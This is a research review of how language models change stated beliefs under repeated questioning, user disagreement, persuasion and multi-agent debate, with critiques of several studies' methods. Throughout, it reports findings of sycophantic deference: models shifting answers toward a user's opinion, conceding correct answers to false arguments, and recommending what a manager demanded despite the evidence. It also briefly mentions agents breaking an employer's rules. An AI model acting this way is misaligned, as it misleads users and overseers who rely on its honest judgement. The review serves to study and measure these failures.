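Nearly every game contained at least one change. Luo and colleagues set the sampling temperature to zero for these models, so each model always picked the most likely next word. Random sampling therefore can't explain the changes.

The models were probably not abandoning a choice, though. The choice appears nowhere in the conversation, so a model has to produce a new one each time the researchers ask. GPT-4o and Claude never contradicted themselves in the number games, even though their reported number kept changing. This fits a model that keeps its answers compatible with at least one item on the list and names one such item on request. Consistency would even require some changes. If a model reports 35 and then answers "no" to "Is it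 35?", it must name another number from then on.

Luo and colleagues say that the target stays fixed if the prompt contains it, but their results table doesn't include that condition. Their training of a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model indicates that keeping a hidden choice steady and answering consistently are separate skills. Training the model to keep its probabilities close to those at its first report reduced changes of target from 37% of turns to 14%, but it still contradicted itself in every game. Training it only to name the same target cut contradictions to 14% of games, but the target still changed on 32% of turns.

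### Drift that levels off

In *Drift No More?*, Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025) argue that a model's drift from its instructions settles at a stable level, rather than growing as the conversation gets longer, as people often assume. They measured drift as the difference between the model's next-word probabilities and those of GPT-4.1 given the same conversation. This captures divergence in what the two models write, which doesn't require either model to hold any particular belief.

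In one task, models rewrote a passage eight times as three formal bullet points while the user asked for an increasingly chatty style. In the other, models played customers with fixed goals in simulated shopping and airline conversations. The divergence fluctuated in both tasks but did not grow steadily. Reminding the simulated customers of their goals on the fourth and seventh turns lowered their average divergence by 6% to 12%, and a judge model rated their replies as better aligned with the goals.

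Dongre and colleagues regressed the change in divergence on its current level, much as the Martingale Score does with beliefs, and interpreted a negative slope as a restoring force that pulls the models back. But if the divergence on each turn were an independent random draw around a fixed average, a lower value would usually follow a high one, and the slope would be −1. Four of the six fitted slopes were between −0.96 and −1.25, so these data can't distinguish a restoring force from noise around a level that never drifted.

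The other two slopes were −1.43 and −2.44. A slope of −2.44 multiplies any distance from the average by −1.44 each turn, which would make the swings grow without limit. With only eight turns per run, this slope is more likely a poor estimate. The reminders also didn't always lower the estimated stable level. For the larger Llama model in the rewriting task, it rose from 14.8 to 15.7.

### Tracking the user's beliefs

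*BeliefShift* (Myakala, Agrawal and Manche, 2026) measures how well a model tracks a user's opinions, not whether the model's own beliefs drift. The benchmark contains 2,400 simulated histories of a user talking to an assistant over 10 to 50 sessions about health, politics, personal values and products. The user's opinions change between sessions, sometimes because of new evidence and sometimes without any. A model reads the transcript of a session and predicts the user's opinions as numbers between −1 and 1, which the researchers compare with ratings by human annotators.

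BeliefShift tests how well a model tracks the user's beliefs and does not measure the model's own. The transcripts are fixed in advance, so a model under test can't influence the user. Myakala and colleagues nevertheless describe low scores on their drift measure as a sign that models nudge users towards new opinions.

The formula for this measure adds to the problem. For sessions without new evidence, the score is 1 minus the average cosine similarity between the predicted change and the user's real change. Cosine similarity is 1 if two changes point the same way and 0 if they are unrelated. The formula therefore gives a perfect score of 1 whenever the user's opinion didn't change, whatever the model predicted, and a score of 0 to a model that perfectly tracked a real change.

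The main finding is a trade-off between following real changes and resisting drift. With earlier sessions available, GPT-4o scored 0.83 for following evidence-based changes and 0.61 for resisting drift, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 0.74 and 0.81. GPT-4o may have scored lower on drift only because it detected changes in the user that had no evidence behind them. The benchmark is more useful as a test of memory, since retrieving five relevant earlier sessions raised the score for following evidence-based changes by 0.09 on average.

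### Separating the causes of drift

A belief can differ between two rounds because the model samples its words at random, because the context has changed, or because the model gives more weight to evidence that fits its existing belief. Psychologists call the last of these motivated reasoning, although an experiment on a language model can detect the pattern but not a motive.

Researchers can measure the first cause by asking the same question many times in identical, separate conversations. The spread of the answers shows how much change to expect from chance. Setting the temperature to zero removes this randomness, but a model may still answer differently after a trivial change in wording, which is an effect of context.

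To separate the effect of a conversation's content from the effect of its length, an experiment needs a control conversation of the same length on an unrelated subject. If a model's view of gun control shifts as much after 80,000 words about gardening as after 80,000 words of political philosophy, the arguments didn't cause the shift. A third group could read political philosophy with the opposite leaning. If the model's view moves toward whichever text it read, the content is affecting that view, though perhaps more strongly than it should.

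Motivated reasoning is harder to establish, because testing for it requires varying the starting belief while holding the new evidence fixed. One could bring one copy of an agent to 0.8 confidence in a claim and another to 0.2, then show both the same report, with a likelihood ratio of 2 in favour of the claim. Both should gain 0.69 in log-odds, which takes them to 0.89 and 0.33. If the copy at 0.8 gains more log-odds than the other from supporting evidence and loses less from opposing evidence, that suggests the agent's existing view affects how it weighs evidence. The result isn't conclusive, though, if the copy at 0.2 learned something earlier that gives it reason to distrust the report. The Martingale Score can't replace such an experiment, because the models it is applied to choose their own starting beliefs and generate their own arguments.

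### What a stored record can prevent

Writing a belief down solves the problem in the guessing game, where the model had no fixed choice to refer to. It also stops an agent from producing a new number every time somebody asks. If code allows the number to change only when new evidence arrives, repeating a question can't change it. The record also keeps the old number, so a reviewer can see in which round a belief changed and what the agent had just read.

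But a record can also accumulate noise. Suppose a model computes each round's credence from the stored one and adds a random error with a standard deviation of 0.02. After 25 rounds, the accumulated error has a standard deviation of 0.10, whereas the error in a fresh estimate would still have a standard deviation of 0.02. In Murphy's tests, forecasts from two of three models varied less with a record than without one, but the runs lasted at most ten steps.

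A record also does not remove the influence of the rest of the prompt. In the chemistry experiments, models kept choosing recipes close to those already listed in their context, even when their reasoning showed an intention to explore. Akke and colleagues then deleted the list of past experiments and let the agent learn from them only through a statistical tool. The agent chose less familiar recipes and its actions matched its intention better, although the effect on its results was mixed. This suggests that a summary helps more when it replaces the raw history than when it is added to it.

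A stored credence is part of the model's context. A model that reads "this supplier is reliable, 0.8" before an ambiguous email may interpret the email more favourably. A fixed update rule will not correct this bias, because it only adds up the ratings it is given. Designers could guard against this by having a separate model judge each new piece of evidence without seeing the stored number.

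## Revision when someone argues back

An agent may have to revise a belief when nothing has happened except that someone disagrees. Disagreement can still be evidence. Suppose an agent has a credence of 0.8 in one of two answers, and an independent adviser who is right 70% of the time picks the other. The adviser had a 30% chance of doing this if the agent is right and a 70% chance if the agent is wrong, so

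new odds = 4 × 0.3/0.7 = 1.71,

which is a credence of 0.63. The agent should become less sure but keep its answer. It should switch only if the adviser's accuracy exceeds its own credence. If the adviser had agreed instead, the credence would have risen to 0.90. The two pieces of advice have equal weight in log-odds, but one lowers the credence by 0.17 and the other raises it by 0.10. A bigger reaction to criticism than to agreement is therefore not always a bias.

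An agent may need to change its confidence more when an adviser gives a reason. If the adviser points out a fact that is ten times as likely if the agent is wrong as if it is right, that fact alone should lower the agent's confidence from 0.8 to 0.29. The agent shouldn't then also give the adviser's opinion full weight, because the opinion may rest on the same fact. Repetition justifies no further change, so an agent that counted the adviser's disagreement three times, with no reason given, would wrongly fall from 0.8 to 0.24.

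### Advice from a model of stated accuracy

Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) set up nearly the same situation at Google DeepMind in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*. A model chose between two possible latitudes for a city, such as 16.8 or 25.3 for Ban Pa Sak. The researchers measured its confidence from its output probabilities, rescaled to match its accuracy. In a second prompt, they told it that another model, with a stated accuracy between 50% and 100%, had given the same answer, the other answer, or an answer that was blanked out. The researchers had invented this second model, so they could pair any advice with any stated accuracy.

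They also varied whether the model could see its own first answer or only "xx" in its place. Hiding the answer removes the model's only record of it, which is the text in its prompt, whereas a person would still remember an answer they had just given. The table gives results for Gemma 3 12B, which answered 2,000 questions under each of 36 conditions. The last two columns compare its final confidence in its first answer with the confidence that Bayes's rule would have produced.

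| Advice | Changed answer, first answer hidden | Changed answer, first answer shown | Excess confidence, hidden | Excess confidence, shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | about 12% | 0% | 0.00 | +0.21 |
| Agrees | near 0% | 0% | +0.05 | +0.09 |
| Disagrees | 85.0% | 39.2% | −0.30 | +0.09 |

When the model received no advice and couldn't see its first answer, its confidence was almost exactly right. Showing it that answer raised its confidence by 0.21, although the answer contained no new information.

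Opposing advice had too much influence. When the first answer was hidden, disagreement changed the model's confidence by 2.58 times as much as Bayes's rule required, while agreement changed it by 1.10 times as much. If an adviser with 60% accuracy disagreed, a Bayesian would keep any answer held with confidence above 0.60. Gemma switched more often than not unless its initial confidence was above 0.92. For a 70% adviser, its threshold was 0.96. For a 50% adviser, it was 0.77, even though the prompt explained that 50% was random chance.

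These two errors explain how a model can be both stubborn and too easily moved. In the earlier example, where a 70% adviser disagrees with an agent at 0.8, the agent's confidence should fall by 0.17, to 0.63. If the agent can't see its first answer, its confidence falls 2.58 times as far, to 0.37, and it changes its answer. If it can see its first answer, the opposing advice lowers its confidence by about twice as much as it should, to 0.46, but seeing the answer adds roughly 0.21, which brings it back to 0.67. This is close to the correct value because the two errors mostly cancel. The model is only overconfident when its answer is visible and nobody disagrees, and only oversensitive when the answer has dropped out of its context by the time someone objects.

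Kumaran and colleagues ruled out some simple explanations for the effect of the visible answer. When they gave the model an easy question about even numbers and displayed a wrong answer as its own, it changed that answer 74.5% of the time, so it wasn't just copying. The effect also didn't depend on recalling facts from training, since it was as large when the prompt listed the latitudes of invented cities. But it disappeared when they attributed the visible answer to another model of similar size. A rational agent would show the reverse pattern, because another model's answer is a second opinion, while its own only repeats what it already believed.

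GPT-4o and o1-preview also kept their answers more often when those answers were visible to them. GPT-4o gave too much weight to opposing advice, but the researchers couldn't test this in o1-preview because its output probabilities weren't available. A 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model didn't follow advice at all. A statistical model fitted on four-option trivia questions also predicted Gemma's behaviour on mathematics problems. It had separate terms for initial confidence, answer visibility and each kind of advice.

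The Bayesian standard in this experiment assumes that the adviser's mistakes are independent of the model's. But the prompt says the adviser was trained on the same dataset, and models with the same training may share errors. If they do, agreement between them should count for less. Shared errors wouldn't justify the response to the 50% adviser, however. Kumaran and colleagues suggest that training on human preferences may make models too deferential, but they didn't compare models with and without that training. The experiment also doesn't test arguments, because the adviser gives only verdicts. The model is also told how reliable the adviser is, which real users seldom state.

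### Separating sycophancy from justified updating

A user's opinion usually comes without a stated accuracy, so researchers need another way to decide how much of a model's response is sycophancy. Atwell and colleagues compare three versions of a question. The first asks the model to estimate the probability of an outcome given some evidence. The second adds that a named third party, such as Emma, believes the outcome will occur. The third replaces "Emma believes" with "I believe". The model may reasonably change its estimate between the first and second versions if the opinion is evidence. They measure sycophancy as the additional change in the third.

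The researchers used three kinds of question: how an unfinished conversation will end, whether an action is moral, and whether people in a given country would find it acceptable. The table gives average changes in log-odds when they asked directly for a probability. The last two rows show the smallest model after training intended to reduce the effect.

| Model | Adding a third party's opinion | Changing the third party to the user |
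|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | +0.08 | +0.07 |
| GPT-4o-mini | +0.32 | +0.08 |
| Phi-4 | +0.18 | +0.20 |
| Mistral 7B | +0.26 | +0.35 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | −0.08 | +0.62 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | −0.04 | +1.16 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, BayesSFT | +0.66 | +0.12 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, BayesDPO | +0.29 | +0.41 |

All six untrained models moved significantly further when the opinion was the user's, but by very different amounts. The user effect would move Claude Haiku 4.5 from 0.50 to 0.52 and the smallest Llama from 0.50 to 0.76. GPT-4o-mini moved mostly because somebody held the opinion, and it made little difference who.

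The comparison assumes that the user and the third party are equally well informed. This is reasonable for a question about a stranger's conduct. It would be wrong if the user had taken part in the conversation whose outcome the model is predicting, because the user's stated belief would then be better evidence than the third party's.

Atwell and colleagues also ask whether the user's opinion moves a model's stated posterior further from the one implied by its own prior and likelihoods. Here they treat opinions differently, because the implied posterior includes the original evidence but gives the opinion no weight. Even a justified response to the opinion therefore counts as an error.

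Adding the user's opinion changed the average error by between −0.10 and +0.06 across the six models and two ways of asking for probabilities. The models' errors without any opinion were much larger than these changes, ranging from 0.20 for GPT-4o-mini to 0.45 for Mistral when asked directly. By this measure, inconsistent reasoning about ordinary evidence was a bigger problem than sycophancy.

The researchers explain the mixed results by separating two cases. If a model had already moved too far and the user's opinion pushed it further, its error grew. If it had not moved far enough, the same push usually brought it closer to the right answer, which they call being right for the wrong reason. The first result follows from the definitions, since moving further after overshooting must increase the error. The second is more informative, because a strong push could have carried the models past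 the target.

### Calibration and training for consistency

One proposed remedy adjusts the model's probabilities after it has stated them. It first corrects the priors using questions with known answers. It then multiplies the odds of each stated posterior by the same factor that the correction applied to the odds of its prior, and recalculates the posterior that Bayes's rule requires. Atwell and colleagues report that this significantly reduces the error, whereas correcting the priors alone increases it.

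However, the method can't make an update more consistent in log-odds. Suppose a model has a prior of 0.6 and states a posterior of 0.50 when its own likelihoods imply 0.33. The stated odds are twice what they should be. If calibration lowers the prior to 0.2, it divides all the odds by 6, so the stated posterior becomes 0.14 and the implied one 0.08. The stated odds are still twice what they should be. The gap shrinks from 0.17 to 0.07 only because equal differences in log-odds correspond to smaller differences in probability near 0 and 1. Accordingly, the measured sycophancy, which the researchers calculate in log-odds, hardly changed after calibration.

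The other two remedies train the model further. BayesSFT trains it to reproduce the 600 posteriors that came closest to what its own estimates implied, and to give the same posterior whether or not the prompt mentions an opinion. BayesDPO trains it on pairs of posteriors to prefer the more consistent one. Both significantly reduced the inconsistency of Llama 3.2 1B, the only model the researchers trained.

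BayesSFT and BayesDPO had less even effects on sycophancy. BayesSFT cut the extra response to the user from 1.16 to 0.12, but raised the response to a third party from about zero to 0.66. When the researchers averaged five answers instead of asking once, BayesSFT raised the combined response to a user's opinion from 0.51 to 0.77. The model treated users and third parties more alike, but it did not become less deferential overall. BayesDPO reduced the combined response whether the researchers asked once or averaged five answers. Both remedies train a model to give opinions no weight, so neither teaches it to distinguish an informed user from an uninformed one.

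### Several rounds of persuasion towards a false answer

Users who disagree often do so more than once. Huang, Kwak and An (2026), in *Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Beliefs?*, tested six models on yes-or-no questions about general facts, medical research and whether a text is hateful. GPT-4o wrote messages arguing for the wrong answer through repetition, logic, emotion or claims of credibility, and each model received up to four of them. After each message, the researchers asked the question again in a separate prompt and read the answer from the output probabilities, so they could detect a changed answer even if the model had politely rejected the argument. They kept this check out of the conversation so that it wouldn't affect the next round.

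The table gives the percentage of questions on which the model did not go from a right answer to a wrong one.

| Model | General facts | Medical research | Hateful text |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 84.0% | 42.9% | 88.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 57.9% | 28.8% | 61.1% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 60.7% | 17.2% | 19.6% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 45.3% | 12.7% | 7.2% |
| Mistral 7B | 8.9% | 4.7% | 45.5% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 4.3% | 1.5% | 4.7% |

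For the smallest model, 82.5% of changes came right after the first message. But the smaller Qwen resisted better on average than the larger one. GPT-4o-mini's lead may be partly due to the choice of questions. The researchers kept only those that GPT-4o answered with at least 95% confidence, and a smaller model from the same company may be unusually sure of the same facts.

Changing the style of persuasion had no consistent effect. Instructing GPT-4o-mini to have low self-esteem lowered its resistance by 19 points on average. But polite wording raised Llama 3.2 3B's resistance on general facts from 4.3% to 23.5%, and presenting the persuader as an authority made Mistral more resistant. The main results average over the four kinds of appeal, so they don't show whether a logical argument moved these models more than plain repetition did.

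### Asking for confidence during persuasion

Huang and colleagues expected that asking a model to rate its confidence from 0 to 5 with each answer would make it hold its answers more firmly, as stating an attitude can do for people. In 12 of the 18 combinations of model and question type, the rating made the model less resistant on average. The larger Qwen became less resistant in every condition, and the smaller one's resistance on hateful text fell from 61.1% to 4.9%. Llama 3.2 3B generally became more resistant, as did Mistral on general facts and medical research.

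This is a reason for caution about having a model rewrite the strengths of its own beliefs after every message, as agents with belief boxes do. But it doesn't test such agents directly, because the models produced a new rating each time and had no stored number to keep or revise. The request also changes the format of the answer, and a swing as large as Qwen's might come from that rather than from any reflection on confidence.

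When a model eventually changed its answer, its confidence rating had usually declined over the preceding rounds, and models changed their answers more readily when their initial confidence was lower. A program that monitors stored confidence could therefore detect that an agent is losing a belief before its answer changes, but it would still need a way to judge whether the arguments justified the change.

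### Training models to resist

The researchers then tried two defences: instructing the model to maintain correct answers against persuasive arguments, and fine-tuning it on examples in which it had previously given way. The table shows resistance on such vulnerable questions, averaged over the three subjects.

| Model | No defence | Asked for confidence | Instruction to resist | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
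| GPT-4o-mini | 60.1% | 46.0% | 95.0% | 98.6% |
| Mistral 7B | 35.7% | 27.2% | 72.1% | 79.3% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 33.1% | 21.6% | 59.5% | 63.1% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 39.2% | 19.4% | 41.8% | 41.4% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 13.1% | 11.4% | 39.2% | 13.7% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 9.1% | 15.6% | 24.5% | 11.5% |

Adding a sentence to the prompt achieved most of what fine-tuning did, and it worked better than fine-tuning for both Llama models. The differences between models may partly reflect the training method, because Huang and colleagues trained GPT-4o-mini through OpenAI's service and the open models with a technique that adjusts only a small set of added parameters.

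The larger problem is that every message argued for a false answer, so a model that ignored everything its user said would score 100%. We can't tell from the score whether the fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini learned to recognize bad arguments or learned never to change its answer.

*Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion* (2024) tested models on an equal mix of cases where they start out right and meet an argument for a wrong answer, and cases where they start out wrong and meet an argument for the right one. Training only on resistance helped when the model started out right but left it unable to accept corrections. Training only on acceptance generally had the opposite effect. Training on both gave the best overall accuracy. It also helped Llama 3.1 70B, even though the training data came from models about a tenth of its size, so the benefit doesn't seem to depend on one model's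 particular mistakes.

### Readiness to concede and ability to discriminate

Even two separate success rates can mislead, because a model that becomes more stubborn will concede less to everyone. Basta, Haghighi and colleagues (2026), in *Correction or Manipulation?*, address this with signal detection theory, which psychologists use to separate a person's ability to detect something from their willingness to report it. Let H be the share of cases in which a model concedes when the user is right, and F the share in which it concedes when the user is wrong. Then

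discrimination: d′ = z(H) − z(F)

reluctance to concede: c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

where z converts a share into a position on the standard normal curve, so that z(0.5) is 0.

Suppose one model concedes to 90% of correct challenges and 60% of incorrect ones, while another concedes to 50% and 15%. Both have a d′ of about 1.0, although the second looks much safer. They differ only in reluctance, which is −0.8 for the first and +0.5 for the second. An instruction that turned the first model into the second would cut its wrongful concessions by three quarters, but it would also make the model reject many more valid corrections and would not improve its judgement.

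Basta and colleagues applied the same pressure to seven models on questions they consistently got right and questions they consistently got wrong. The user simply disagreed, claimed expertise, repeated the demand or cited a source. Only two of the models, both versions of OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna, were good at distinguishing wrong answers they should concede from right answers they should defend. Citing a source that the model couldn't look up made five of the seven more likely to concede and four worse at making this distinction. Stronger wording had little additional effect.

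Another instruction, more careful than "resist persuasion", told the model to treat the user's word as a reason to recheck its answer, and to change the answer only if the check or some verifiable content supported the change. This is close to what a Bayesian would recommend for a user of unknown reliability. The instruction mostly changed how readily the models conceded, and it improved discrimination in only one of them. In a separate experiment with customer-support agents, conceding on answers did not predict whether a model would break its employer's rules.

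A model can have a high d′ without recognizing good corrections. The user is right on one set of questions and wrong on another, and the model may be less sure of the answers it gets wrong. It would then concede more often to correct users without evaluating what they said. That would still be useful, and it is what the adviser calculation recommends, but it wouldn't depend on the argument. Basta and colleagues therefore describe d′ as a measure of behaviour on their chosen questions.

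### Varying evidence and pressure separately

None of the experiments so far varies what a user says independently of how hard the user pushes. *BeliefScope* (Guo and Cui, 2026) comes closest. Guo and Cui wrote 36 scenarios, each with a claim to judge, such as "The patient should receive antibiotics". Each scenario comes in four versions, with or without a relevant new fact and with or without pressure from someone like a manager or customer. The fact and the pressure favour the same conclusion. Versions without the fact contain an irrelevant hint towards that conclusion instead, and those without pressure mention the same person but no demand.

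Models gave a probability, a verdict (oppose, uncertain or support) and a recommendation on a five-point scale from strongly against to strongly in favour. The table shows how far answers moved on average in the direction the fact or pressure favoured. For verdicts and recommendations, this is the share of comparisons that moved in that direction minus the share that moved the other way. An asterisk marks an effect whose 95% interval excludes zero.

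| Response | Qwen3 8B: evidence | Qwen3 8B: pressure | Llama 3.1 8B: evidence | Llama 3.1 8B: pressure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict | +0.35* | +0.12* | +0.20* | +0.02 |
| Probability (points) | +5.6 | +0.6 | +0.6 | −8.6* |
| Recommendation | −0.04 | +0.18* | +0.07 | −0.02 |

Qwen's verdicts changed more in response to evidence than to pressure, but its recommendations changed only in response to pressure. An agent could therefore record a sensible belief about the patient and still recommend what the manager wanted.

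Llama's probabilities moved in the opposite direction to the pressure. This may be partly because Llama was confused about the question. It was the least consistent of three models when asked about both a claim and its negation, and it gave the same verdict three times in a row in only 49% of cases, compared with 98% for Qwen. In a related test with Gemma 3 12B, stating which claim each number referred to reversed the apparent direction of the model's response to evidence about the negated claim.

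Whether a model looks compliant or independent can also depend on the control a study uses. Qwen's verdicts appear to move with pressure when the person in the control version makes no suggestion, but against it when that person encourages the model to weigh the evidence.

Guo and Cui also tested instructions to resist pressure. For Gemma, the instruction reduced average movement in the demanded direction by 9 points but increased the total movement caused by pressure, in either direction, by 7 points. Gemma had partly switched from giving in to doing the opposite, so its beliefs still depended on what other people demanded. An instruction that also told the model to update on evidence worked better in one respect, raising Gemma's response to evidence under pressure by 23 points, although the interval runs from 11 to 44. The gains for Qwen and Llama were too uncertain to establish an effect.

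The design separates the effect of evidence from that of pressure, but it doesn't separate good arguments from bad ones. A relevant fact is either present or absent, with no likelihood ratio to show how much it should change a belief. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (2026) found only slight agreement between models and people about which real arguments changed a mind, but people are also swayed by weak arguments, so their reactions can't supply the missing standard. A direct test of argument quality would need several arguments for the same conclusion with known likelihood ratios, such as 1, 2 and 10, each delivered once as a mild suggestion and once as an insistent demand. A rational agent would change its belief more as the ratio increased, and by the same amount for both deliveries.

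## Belief strengths in debates between agents

In most of the persuasion experiments, only one side could change its mind. In a debate between agents, every agent reads the others' views and revises its own, so each agent's opinion becomes evidence for the rest. If other agents adopt one agent's mistake, that agent can take their agreement as independent support. Belief Engine and CHAL both stage such debates, mostly on questions without agreed answers. On questions with known answers, researchers can also check whether debate brings the agents closer to the truth.

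### A model in which debate changes nothing on average

*Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) gives a mathematical model of debate. Each agent keeps a positive number for every possible answer, and this number works like a count of past votes for that answer. The agent's credence in an answer is that answer's number divided by the sum of the agent's numbers for all answers. Each round has three steps.

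1. Every agent draws a set of answer probabilities at random from a Dirichlet distribution. The average of this distribution is the agent's current credences, and its spread shrinks as the counts grow.
2. Every agent picks an answer at random according to those probabilities.
3. Every agent reads the answers of its neighbours and its own, and adds one to an answer's count for each agent that gave it.

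Suppose five agents all read one another, and each starts with a count of 3 for the correct answer and 2 for a wrong one, which gives a credence of 0.60 in the correct answer. If four of them answer correctly, the counts become 7 and 3, and the credence rises to 0.70. If only two do, the counts become 5 and 5, and the credence falls to 0.50. On average, three answer correctly, which makes the counts 6 and 4 and leaves the credence at 0.60.

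The general proof follows the same steps. Let p be an agent's credence in the correct answer, S the total of its counts, and n the number of agents whose answers it reads. Its count for the correct answer is pS. If those n agents also have an average credence of p, then on average np of them will answer correctly, so

expected new credence = (pS + np) / (S + n) = p.

The condition about the average holds for identical agents that all read one another, because they start with the same counts and add the same votes. It can fail if agents read only some of the others. In one example from Choi and colleagues, four agents are arranged in a ring and only one answers correctly. The agent opposite doesn't read that answer, so its credence falls to 0.2 while both its neighbours are at 0.4, and its credence is then expected to rise. When agents start with different credences, the result holds for their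 pooled credence if they all read one another and their counts have equal totals.

The average over all debates stays constant, but each debate drifts and then settles at a level that depends on chance. It settles because early votes matter more than later ones. Five new votes make up half of a total of 10 but only a third of a total of 15. The agents become firmer in their views without becoming more accurate.

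### A flat average is not a sign of rationality

This theorem resembles the martingale property of a rational reasoner, but it concerns a different average. A rational reasoner expects no change by its own lights, but somebody who knows that the claim is true should expect informative evidence to raise the reasoner's credence. For a Bayesian with credence p,

expected future credence, if the claim is true = p + V/p,

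where V is the variance of the future credence as the reasoner itself foresees it. In the earlier audit example, where a credence of 0.8 moves to 0.95 or 0.65, V is 0.0225. If the supplier really is reliable, the expected credence after the audit is 0.83. If not, it is 0.69. The reasoner gives these cases weights of 0.8 and 0.2, which brings the average back to 0.8.

Choi and colleagues' theorem is about an agent's credence in the correct answer, as seen by someone who knows which answer is correct. If a rational agent's credence in that answer doesn't rise on average, the agent has learned nothing and should not have changed its credence. The agents in the model do change their credences, so those changes are noise. They treat the answers of identical copies as new evidence, although each answer is a random draw from a belief they already share.

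The model also leaves out arguments. A wrong answer counts for as much as a right one, whatever reasons come with it. If correct answers came with better reasons and each added 1.2 to the count instead of 1, three correct answers out of five would raise the credence from 0.60 to 0.62. The theorem therefore can't show that real debates are useless, because it assumes that correct answers are no more persuasive than wrong ones.

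### Debate against a simple vote

Choi and colleagues tested five copies of Qwen2.5-7B and five of Llama 3.1 8B on seven sets of questions, including arithmetic, school mathematics, medicine, formal logic and common sense. The agents read one another's responses, revised their own and voted at the end. The researchers compared this with a vote on the agents' first answers, before any debate. The table gives average accuracy when every agent read all the others' responses.

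| Method | Qwen, all sets | Qwen, without arithmetic | Llama, all sets | Llama, without arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | 72.1% | 70.5% | 62.0% | 60.2% |
| Two rounds of debate | 73.8% | 73.4% | 69.3% | 67.2% |
| Five rounds of debate | 70.5% | 71.1% | 67.6% | 64.7% |
| Vote without debate | 76.9% | 73.2% | 72.4% | 69.7% |

The vote did best on both models, and it needs only five responses, while two rounds of debate need fifteen. For Qwen, though, the vote's whole lead comes from arithmetic, where it scored 99% and the two-round debate scored 76%. On the other six sets, the two-round debate did as well as the vote. The two methods also nearly tied on a larger Qwen model and on GPT-4. When the researchers gave the agents different roles, such as doctor and psychologist, debate slightly beat voting on medical questions, 84.2% to 82.4%.

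Whether debate beats voting depends on how researchers extract the agents' answers. With the extraction method from an earlier study, debate won on school mathematics by 75.3% to 67.0%. When Choi and colleagues made every agent state its final answer in a fixed format, voting won by 94.0% to 88.7%.

They also checked the theorem directly by tracking the average accuracy of individual debaters. It stayed nearly flat on most sets from the first round to the fifth, but Qwen's fell from 49.4% to 40.5% on formal logic. The first exchange seems to have lowered accuracy more. Qwen averaged 81.4% on arithmetic when it answered alone, but the debaters averaged only 54.0% in round one. These declines are a good reason to vote without debating, but they are also evidence against a model in which average accuracy doesn't change.

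Voting helps because it amplifies small advantages. If each agent has a 60% chance of answering correctly, a majority of five is right 68% of the time and a majority of 101 about 98% of the time. This works only on questions where the model's most likely answer is correct. On other questions, adding votes makes a wrong answer more likely to win.

### Making the truth more persuasive

Debate can raise average accuracy if something favours correct answers. Choi and colleagues first did this with an answer key. Once an agent gave the correct answer, they fixed that answer for the rest of the debate. For Qwen, average accuracy after five rounds rose from 70.8% to 82.9%. They treat this as an upper bound on what a bias towards the truth could achieve. But much of the gain may come from repeated attempts. An agent with a 60% chance of success on each independent attempt would reach 84% after two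 if it could stop at the first success, even if it never read another agent's work.

Two other interventions need no answer key. In one, an agent keeps its answer if that answer matched the majority in the previous round. In the other, each agent adopts the majority answer from the previous round with 30% probability. They raised accuracy after five rounds to 75.2% and 75.8%, slightly below the 76.9% for voting without debate. Both make the debate more like a vote, which may be why they help.

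### Confidence escalation

Debaters can also become more confident as a debate goes on. Prasad and Nguyen (2025), in *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win*, had ten models debate six policy motions in three rounds of speeches. After each speech, the models privately rated their confidence of winning from 0 to 100. Opponents wrote their speeches at the same time, so each had read only the other's speeches from earlier rounds. Each condition had 60 debates.

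| Opponents | After opening | After rebuttal | After closing | Both sides above 75% at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Different models | 72.9 | 77.7 | 83.3 | 61.7% |
| Identical models | 64.1 | 69.1 | 75.2 | 35.0% |
| Identical, told the odds are 50% | 50.0 | 55.8 | 57.1 | 0% |
| Identical, confidence made public | 63.5 | 69.4 | 74.2 | 33.3% |

Only one side can win, so the two sides' estimates of their own chances should add up to 1. After the closing speeches, they added up to 1.67 on average between different models and 1.50 between identical ones. The debates between identical models are better evidence of overconfidence, because neither side had reason to think itself the stronger debater. Even models told that their chance was 50% raised their confidence by 7 points.

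Prasad and Nguyen call it logically impossible for both sides to be more than 75% confident of winning, which is too strong for a single debate. Each side had just written a closing speech that its opponent hadn't read, so two reasonable debaters could each be encouraged by their own speech. But private information can't explain the averages, because it should lower reasonable debaters' confidence as much as it raises it, on average.

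A predictable rise in confidence also violates the martingale property. He and colleagues found no significant entrenchment when models debated forecasting questions, but their Martingale Score measures whether changes depend on the starting belief, so it would miss an increase that was the same for every debater. The two experiments also concern different beliefs, since a debater can become surer that it will win without becoming surer that the motion is right.

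Instructions to argue for one side may affect a model's estimate of its chances. When Prasad and Nguyen told debaters to also consider why the opponent might win, confidence rose only from 67% to 70%. The instruction nearly stopped the escalation but left most of the initial overconfidence. All ten models date from early 2025 or before, so the size of the effect may differ in current models.

### Agents that show each other their confidence

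Making confidence public barely changed these results, even though a debater could see that an identical opponent was just as confident of winning. Sharing confidence might help more when agents are trying to find the right answer than when they are trying to beat each other, because an agent with knowledge of the subject could signal that its answer deserves more weight.

Lin and Hooi (2025), in *Enhancing Multi-Agent Debate System Performance via Confidence Expression*, tested this with their ConfMAD system. Two models answer a question and then debate it for two rounds, giving each answer a confidence score from 0 to 100. The score is either derived from the answer's output probabilities or stated by the model. In most versions, the researchers first calibrate the scores on separate questions with known answers, so that a 70 from one model means about the same as a 70 from the other. The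 table compares debates without scores to debates with calibrated scores, all with GPT-4o-mini as one of the debaters.

| Partner and questions | No scores | Scores from output probabilities | Stated scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B, hard arithmetic problems | 62.1% | 63.2% | 65.5% |
| Llama 3.1 70B, mixed reasoning | 73.0% | 76.3% | 76.7% |
| Llama 3.1 70B, general knowledge | 78.3% | 83.3% | 83.1% |
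| Llama 3.1 70B, mathematics | 69.3% | 71.1% | 72.5% |
| Phi-4, hard arithmetic problems | 69.3% | 74.7% | 73.0% |
| Phi-4, mixed reasoning | 73.8% | 77.7% | 78.1% |
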